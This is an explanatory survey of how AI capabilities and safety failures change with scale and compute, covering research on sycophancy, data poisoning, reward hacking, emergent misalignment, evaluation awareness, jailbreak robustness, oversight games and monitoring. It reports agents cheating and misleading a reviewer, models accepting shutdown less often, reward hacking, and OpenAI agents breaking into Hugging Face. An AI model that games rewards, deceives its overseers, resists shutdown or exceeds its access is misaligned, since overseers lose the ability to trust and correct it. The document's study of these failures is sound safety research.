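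Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises METR's tasks because a program can score all of them, they involve no other people or agents, and few of them punish mistakes. He also thinks METR timed too few people and drew them from too narrow a group. Some of this can now be measured. Naam estimates that models are 80% reliable on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Projections from the ECI and METR's data are about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

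Part of this gap arises because METR defines horizons by how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. The remaining factor of three or four probably reflects how messy real work is. Witkin is therefore right that the horizons exaggerate what models can do in practice. But success on real tasks at OpenAI has risen too, so he goes too far in saying that we can learn almost nothing from METR's work about where AI is heading.

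Epoch AI gives the main reply to the sceptics, calling scale the dominant driver of AI progress because more compute, power and data have consistently produced better models. METR saw no major bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms at Anthropic that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in this. Both points are reasons to expect further gains of the same kind, but they don't show that the missing abilities will come with them.

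### What more compute has not removed

Models are still much less reliable on long tasks than their 50% horizons suggest. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Naam puts the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, at about four hours. Reliability has improved quickly, although METR changed its task suite between the two results, so they aren't strictly comparable. There is still a gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, and a model with an 80% horizon of four hours fails one in five tasks of that length.

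Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

Models do worst at work without a clear right answer. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits how developers train them, because reinforcement learning needs a score, and it's hard to score a choice of research direction when nobody will know for years whether it was right. More compute would help here if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to other work, but so far they have only partly done so.

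*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models keep making false statements because most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. If a wrong answer instead lost the model nine points, guessing would raise its expected score only when it was more than 90% sure. Developers could make that change without extra compute.

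Some errors begin in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't infer them from other facts, and training a larger model on the same text doesn't fix this. A model could still avoid giving a wrong birthday by looking it up or admitting that it doesn't know.

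## Experiments on which safety failures shrink or grow with scale

Researchers can study safety failures the same way they study gains in capability. They keep the method fixed, change only the scale (the model's size, its training compute or the length of its reasoning), and record how often the model fails.

Few experiments vary only scale. Researchers outside the large companies can't train a frontier model, so most of them compare open models that a developer released in several sizes. Others compare whatever models they can get, which differ in data and safety training as well as size. The results also may not carry over to larger or newer models. A trend can reverse beyond the largest model studied, some failures may appear only in larger models, and developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did at the time of the early experiments.

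### Safety tests and general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety tests measure anything besides general ability. The title refers to passing off an advance in capability as an advance in safety. They combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that best separates the models (the first principal component). This captured about 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores.

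They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% means the reverse order, and a value near zero means no relation. They did the same for training compute, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the models. A higher score on a safety test always means a safer model, so a negative number in the table means that more capable models did worse.

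| Safety test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Judging everyday moral situations (ETHICS) | 82% | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% | 83% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% | 80% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33% | 34% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% | −15% |
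| Avoiding harmful acts in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −50% | −32% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | −67% | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% | −91% |

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low, and by that standard bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) were only weakly correlated with capability. More capable models were better at recognising a moral problem, but they flattered users more and behaved worse in the games. The result in the last row is true almost by definition, because WMDP is a quiz on hazardous subjects and models that know more do better on quizzes.

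The choice of measure can change the result, as it does for calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. When calibration was measured by the commonly used Brier score, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy itself, and the correlation was only 20% with a measure that doesn't.

This study is now mainly of historical interest, since its stronger models included Llama 3 70B, which is far behind current ones. Its models also came from different companies, with different safety training. In a related study, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 and measured capability with two knowledge tests. One of their safety tests put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models,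 the more capable ones tended to do worse on this test, with a correlation of −44% between capability and safety. When they added 19 more models, the correlation weakened to −16%, and among the 19 alone it was 7%. The correlation between capability and resisting jailbreaks was 8% among the first 21 models and 34% among all 40.

Wang and colleagues call these results exploratory, and the margins of error are wide enough that neither change is certain. Small samples can also mislead. Two of their safety tests seemed to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −64%, but across 18 models the correlation was 2%.

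Their results support the distinction between knowing what is safe and doing it. Models that scored higher on general knowledge were clearly better at telling safe from unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents' actions, with a correlation of 71%. Yet according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), several benchmarks show agents recognising that an action is unsafe and taking it anyway.

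### Flattery

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger language models more often repeat a user's preferred answer, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) repeated their tests on Google's PaLM models. The questions were about opinions on topics such as politics, and the prompt revealed the user's view. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10% at 540 billion. Training the models to follow instructions increased agreement further.

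A larger model may agree with a user's stated views because it predicts text better. People who state a view tend to write more text that agrees with it, and an accurate predictor continues that pattern. This would explain why Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found some sycophancy before any training on human preferences. They tested 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt. The pretrained models mostly didn't drop a correct answer when the user objected, but every model with later training did.

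The two habits therefore have different origins, and it isn't obvious how more pretraining compute would remove either. But Yao and colleagues compared stages of training, so their work doesn't show whether either habit still grows with size. More recent evidence on size is limited. In *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), stronger models were more likely to accept a wrong hint on hard mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 never accepted one on the hard problems but did in 24% to 32% of cases on easier ones, which suggests that a model needs some skill to justify a wrong answer. In the eight failures the researchers traced, the model typically worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and gave the hint as its answer anyway.

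### Other tasks on which larger models do worse

Flattery is one case of inverse scaling, in which performance gets worse as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McenzieKenzie, 2023) reported 11 such tasks from a public prize contest. It proposed four causes: repeating memorised text instead of following instructions, copying bad patterns from the training data, answering an easier question than the real one, and learning the wrong lesson from correct examples.

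A task called hindsight neglect is an example of the last of these. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the model has to say whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In every example in the prompt, the good bets happened to win and the bad bets lost. The model must then judge a good bet that lost. A model that has learned from the examples to judge bets by their outcome will wrongly say no, and larger models picked up this pattern more readily.

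Many of these trends didn't last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on the 11 tasks and found that performance recovered on six. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the trend U-shaped or flat on every task. Extending the original curves would have predicted a growing problem, but larger models partly solved it.

Newer work still finds some inverse scaling. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems in standard benchmarks on which larger models do worse, making up 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark. Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters solved 48% to 68% of them, while those with 70 billion or more solved 41% to 54%. The size of this gap is hard to interpret because the researchers chose problems on which larger models did worse, and some of those would turn up by chance. Telling the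 models to be brief reversed the order, so the larger models probably could solve the problems but went wrong in long answers.

### Worse answers from longer reasoning

More inference compute can also make models less accurate. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, hid very easy questions among distractions. In one task, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had, which was always two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned for longer.

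With five distractions, DeepSeek's R1 was right in 70% of its shortest attempts and only 30% of its longest. This doesn't prove that length caused the errors, because a model may reason longer when it is already confused. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, R1's accuracy didn't fall in this way, but Opus 4's still did.

In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing it a few examples of students with their grades largely fixed this. On standard arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy.

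The researchers also ran safety tests, including one on whether models accept being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of answers in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 accepted this fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at about 71% for R1. Most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend. The shutdown test measures what a model writes about being switched off, which may differ from what it would do.

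### Poisoned training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the internet, where an attacker can plant documents that teach a model a hidden harmful behaviour. If the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the text, larger training sets would offer some protection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, following the Chinchilla rule.

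The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents at every size. The largest training set was 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of text that the attacker had to poison fell by about the same factor. Poisoning later training on smaller datasets showed the same pattern.

This is one of the cleanest results on scale and safety because the researchers trained the models themselves, controlling both data and size. It suggests that larger training sets give attackers more places to plant text without raising the amount they need. However, current models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, and the experiment doesn't show how well a company's filters would catch the planted documents.

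### Exploiting a flawed reward

Developers often train an assistant by building a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then adjusting the assistant to score well with it. The reward model makes mistakes, so if developers optimise too hard, the assistant learns to give answers that the reward model overrates, and its score rises while the real quality of its answers falls.

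In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured how optimising against a reward model affects the real quality of answers. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised answers to score well on a smaller model and used the gold model to check their quality.

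The gold score R followed two formulas:

- R = d(α − βd), when the model writes many answers and the reward model picks the best;
- R = d(α − β log d), when the developer uses RL.

Here d measures how far the model's answers have changed from its original ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it.

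In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, it rises to 1.25 at d = 2.5 and falls back to zero at d = 5. Halving β doubles both the best score and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still fitted when they went up to 60,000.

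Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, allowed more optimisation before quality fell. But enlarging the assistant from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters made almost no difference to when quality peaked or how far the two scores diverged. Optimising past the peak made quality worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second formula also fits methods that skip the separate reward model, and that smaller models relied more on crude features such as answer length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found a clear law for the amount of preference data.

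A larger reward model isn't always more robust than a smaller one trained differently. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers in which one was good and the other gamed the score. On average, they scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of cases. For most ways of gaming the score, the largest model did worse than some much smaller ones.

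### Reward hacking in newer models

Several experiments from 2026 compare reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in scoring, across model sizes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen models on medical questions with a weak AI grader and used three stronger models to check the results. The stronger models judged that the models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters gave better answers. But the share of newly earned credit that the stronger models rejected grew about as fast as in a smaller model.

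Other results conflict with each other. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less, though the best combination of size, reward and data still left a hacking rate of 11.9% at 32 billion parameters. In the environment used by *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), hacking appeared only in models that were large enough, at a rate of 48% with 7 billion parameters and 65% with 14 billion. The difference may depend on whether the task or the exploit is harder. Greater size helps a model do a hard task honestly, but it also helps the model find exploits that smaller models can't.

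The amount of RL seems to matter more than size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining data. V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating good answers, hacked in 0.4% to 0.8% of cases. R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, hacked in 12% to 16%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't perfect, but models from other companies showed the same pattern. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked individual models through training. On programming problems outside the training set, the hacking rate of one of them, Qwen3-8B, rose from 3% before RL to 17% after it.

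This matters for current models, which get far more reinforcement learning (RL), but it doesn't mean that every increase in RL causes more reward hacking. If the model couldn't cheat the test, the same training would reward only correct work.

### Misalignment that spreads from narrow training

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also began to express harmful aims on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for this effect in 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete sentences about, for example, what they would do if someone betrayed them. Comparing the two copies separates the effect of insecure code from the effect of extra training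 in general.

Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion became misaligned in both training runs. The correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67 with code data and 0.90 with medical data.

Two models are weak evidence for a threshold, and size can't be the whole explanation. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 without assistant training is just as large, but it became misaligned in only one of its two runs. The misalignment also appeared late. In five of the seven affected runs, the developer could have stopped training before it began and kept at least 90% of the coding skill.

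### Erratic and consistent failures

Larger models fail less often, but the remaining failures could be more or less dangerous depending on whether they serve a consistent aim. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a group with several members at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, generally asked models each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

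error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeats on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Incoherence is measured as variance divided by total error.

High incoherence isn't necessarily bad. If error is measured as squared distance on a question with four options, a model that always picks the same wrong option has an incoherence of zero. A model that is right 90% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random has an incoherence of 93%, though it is far more accurate. Larger models can therefore become more incoherent because they make fewer consistent mistakes.

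In one experiment, researchers trained small models of increasing size to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily. In Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, incoherence fell with size on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy.

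Task length had a more consistent effect. In every setting the researchers tried, the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that was erratic. Averaging many answers reduces that share, but an agent usually can't average actions it can't undo.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may cause accidents more often than it steadily pursues a wrong goal. But their tasks had correct answers and little error in the reward. They acknowledge that if developers specify a goal badly, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. The results therefore provide little evidence about reward hacking, in which a flaw in the score gives the model a consistent wrong target.

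### Deception and awareness of tests

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave well only during tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that this ability increased regularly with size across 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, but left out Qwen models because their results were anomalous.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included them and found no such law. It used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell tests from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe's score in Google's Gemma 2 models fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5 models, the score went up and down as size increased.

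Probes can produce false trends. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes for deception scored 0.759 on a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.485 on one with 27 billion, which made larger models seem better at hiding deception. After the researchers trained the probes on more varied writing styles, the scores rose to 0.979 and 0.983. Even then, the probes may have been detecting the instruction to deceive instead of deception itself.

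It's unclear whether deception grows with scale. None of these three studies measures how often models of different sizes deceive anyone. Wang and colleagues used a blackmail and leaking test that comes closer, but the link between its results and capability weakened as they added models.

### Which failures shrink, persist and grow

| Group | Failure | Main source | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
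| Shrinks | Repeating misconceptions and misjudging moral situations | Ren and colleagues | Strong for models up to 2024, but not a controlled comparison |
| Shrinks | Failing to recognise unsafe behaviour in a record | Wang and colleagues | Moderate, about 20 models |
| Shrinks | Over-optimisation, as the reward model grows | Gao and colleagues | Strong in one artificial setting, weak across different reward models |
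| Persists | Poisoning with a fixed number of documents | Souly and colleagues | Strong up to 13 billion parameters |
| Persists | Exploiting a weak grader, as the model grows | *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Moderate, since other environments show rises or falls |
| Persists | Erratic failures on hard tasks | Hägele and colleagues | Moderate for long tasks, weak for model size |
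| Persists | Biased decisions and giving in to jailbreaks | Ren and colleagues | Weak, and newer models may resist jailbreaks better |
| Grows | Hazardous knowledge | Ren and colleagues | Strong, and expected from greater general knowledge |
| Grows | Agreeing with the user's opinions | *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* | Strong for older models, weak for current ones |
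| Grows | Reward hacking, with more RL | *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Moderate |
| Grows | Misalignment that spreads from narrow training | Schreiber and Goldstein | Moderate, consistent in only two open models |
| Grows | Distraction, with longer reasoning | Gema and colleagues | Moderate, but only in some models and tasks |

Most of the failures that shrink with scale come from gaps in knowledge or understanding, and larger models know and understand more. Several of the others come from what training rewards. If a grader accepts bad work, extra compute makes the model better at getting the grader's approval but doesn't correct the grader's mistake. Hazardous knowledge grows with scale because it's part of what makes a model capable.

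The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Some models became more distracted by irrelevant facts when they reasoned for longer, even though distraction is a failure of understanding. Over-optimisation, a failure of incentives, shrank when Gao and colleagues enlarged the reward model, because the larger model made the reward more accurate.

Developers' choices can also make a large difference at a given scale. Wang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for capability, the company that made a model accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leaking test, and more than half in the jailbreak test. They had only a few models from each company, so the exact shares are uncertain.

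## Whether compute can be spent on making AI safer

Developers can use compute to work on safety directly, instead of waiting to see which failures shrink as models grow. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed building an AI system roughly as good as a person at alignment research, the work of making AI behave as its developers intend. The company would then use vast amounts of compute to scale up that research and align more capable systems step by step.

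The hopeful argument behind such plans is that the chips used to train a model can also be used to make it safer. Developers can use them for safety training, monitors that watch a model as it acts, large numbers of tests, and AI agents that do safety research. Stronger models should also be better at monitoring, testing and research. If so, the growth in compute that makes models more dangerous also improves these safety measures, which could then keep up with the danger.

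Using compute to make AI safer works only if more compute produces better safety results, people can tell whether those results are correct, and developers set compute aside for safety work.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

Some of the best evidence that more compute can make AI safer comes from tests with jailbreaks and other attacks that use manipulative text. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's first reasoning models. They let the models reason for longer but didn't train them to resist these attacks.

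In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that an attacker had filled with examples of wrong answers for the model to copy. Longer passages worked better, but at any given length, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the model had to find an answer on a web page that contained planted instructions.

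Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They still succeeded at the highest of five reasoning levels, but needed an average of 22.6 attempts, about twice the 11 needed at the lowest. The three levels in between hardly differed.

When an automated attacker reworded harmful requests to hide their purpose, it succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules. The reworded requests were often for information with both harmless and harmful uses, so the answers may not have broken any rule. Extra reasoning can help a model apply a rule to an unfamiliar case, but it can't determine what the rule should be.

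Later work confirmed that more inference compute can make models more robust to attacks, but it also found more limits. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, but when attackers had access to the model's reasoning, more compute made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that longer reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for example because its developer trained it on attacks. Inference compute therefore works best when added to safety training and is a poor substitute for it. Attackers can also use more compute, and in the tests by Zaremba and colleagues, those with more resources usually did better.

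### When a weaker model supervises a stronger one

Developers can also use AI models to supervise other models. This is one form of scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent.

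They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A player rated 400 points above another should win about 10 games in 11. Each model also had a general rating, based on people's votes for the better of two chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating this general rating to skill in each role. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's.

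| Game | The overseer's task | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate was much higher than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Larger gaps lowered the success rates further.

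These rates already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If each check independently had a 10% chance of failing, a chain of seven would more likely than not include at least one failure.

When both the overseer and the model it oversees get stronger, which side gains depends on the task. In debates, stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters gained no advantage over them. In Backdoor Code, attackers improved faster than overseers, mainly because stronger models more often planted flaws that worked, not because they hid them better. A developer could therefore choose forms of supervision that favour the overseer.

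The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because the games were simple and the models, which are now old, were following instructions to misbehave. Engels and colleagues also compared different models, not different amounts of compute per check, so their results don't show how far a weak overseer could catch up by reasoning for longer.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI has published the cost of supervising its models. It expanded its monitoring in August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes simple detectors that read a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger AI investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions and any available reasoning, though the reasoning helps less if it becomes harder to read. If the system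 flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though the share varies widely between tasks. OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the percentage holds as models improve, monitoring will stay affordable, because the compute it needs will grow only as fast as the inference it covers. But OpenAI gave no figure for how much misbehaviour the system catches. Compute also wasn't enough on its own, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it expanded monitoring and secured its research environments.

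### AI agents that do safety research

Several studies in 2026 tested the more ambitious idea of using AI to find new safety methods. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., 2026) presented agents that outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

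In August, Anthropic published a broader test, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and compared scores on three to five benchmarks. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

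For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When another AI model held conversations designed to provoke the failure, the treated models nearly always behaved better than the originals.

For comparison, 28 researchers experienced in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one for deception, while the people closed 20%. But the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also note that researchers at leading companies might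 have done better with more time and resources.

The check on whether the methods damaged other abilities was weak, because it could miss a fall of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Some of the improvement in safety may therefore have made the models less useful.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for the full 48 hours cost about $960, less than a day's pay for one of the human researchers at $150 an hour. Trying 150 methods took about 75 hours on one chip. The agents depended more on good tests than on large amounts of compute, and optimising for a single benchmark didn't produce a fix that worked on other tests.

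In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 examples, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. This is better evidence for the hopeful argument, because the weaker model improved a stronger one. However, the score came from the kind of automated conversations that Sonnet 5 was optimising for, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their fixes persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

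### Safety claims without a test

The study by Chen and colleagues worked because each failure had a score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the most important parts of safety research have no such score. In capability research, a developer can usually test an idea by training a model and running a benchmark. Safety researchers mainly need to know whether a powerful model will do something harmful after release, and they can't safely find out by letting it try. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far it applies to the released model.

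People can be wrong about such things for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether until experiments showed they were wrong. A developer that wrongly concludes a model is safe might release it before anyone finds the mistake.

Combining the evidence is also difficult, even if every study is sound. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 10%. Studies by copies of one AI model are especially likely to share errors, because the copies have the same training.

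Relying on AI agents to do research also makes mistakes harder to find. Training on human approval teaches a model to produce work that looks right to people, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that people miss. The agents may also produce more research than people can carefully review. These problems can arise even if the AI has no bad intentions. An AI that wanted to protect its own goals could also sabotage the research, but Bowkis and colleagues set that danger aside to show that the plan could fail without it.

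Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by agents in Anthropic's study. Most of these agents reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the AI reviewer that checked their proposals. None of the methods chosen as a final result came from cheating. That is reassuring about these agents, but they weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitor that approved their code used the same model as the agents, so it might share their blind spots.

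One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that many known failures have tests, and fixing those faster is valuable even if harder questions remain. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly for this reason, and they accept that their results may not apply to research without clear tests. They also worry that alignment could progress more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for several days, so finding them could take many long, expensive runs. More compute would help, provided researchers knew what to look for.

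A second reply is that developers could train agents on safety questions with known answers and hope the skill carries over to questions without them. But they can't confirm that it has without some way to judge the agents' answers to those questions. They could also divide a hard question into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues think this may help, but some parts will still need difficult judgements, and existing methods don't properly combine answers whose errors are related.

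They suggest testing agents on completed research that is too recent to be in their training data, or on questions that only experts can judge. These tests would show whether an agent's judgement deserves trust, at least on questions that people have been able to answer. The tests wouldn't cover arguments that no person can follow, where Bowkis and colleagues expect very advanced AI to be hardest to check.

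### How much compute safety gets

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to lead the work.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never got close to that share (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. One source said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant 5% a year or almost nothing until the fourth year. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people. It didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment. A New Yorker investigation later put the team's share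 at 1% to 2%, according to a second-hand summary from daily.dev, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the promise as at least 20% of compute for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*. That target is easier to meet because it could include existing work to make products such as ChatGPT safer, whereas the 2023 announcement said the new team's work would be in addition to those efforts.

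Even if OpenAI had kept the original promise, it would soon have mattered much less. By Epoch AI's estimates, 20% of the compute the company had at the end of 2023 would have been only 1.2% of what it was using two years later. The promise covered compute OpenAI had "secured" by 2023, which may have included chips ordered but not yet received. Counting those chips would raise the figure, but the share would still shrink as the company's total compute grew.

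No leading developer appears to have published the share of its compute that went to safety in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI's 20% for monitoring applies only to the inference that the company monitors, and is separate from its earlier promise. Free Press Journal's *Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that most of his company's compute serves users, but this doesn't show how much goes to safety.

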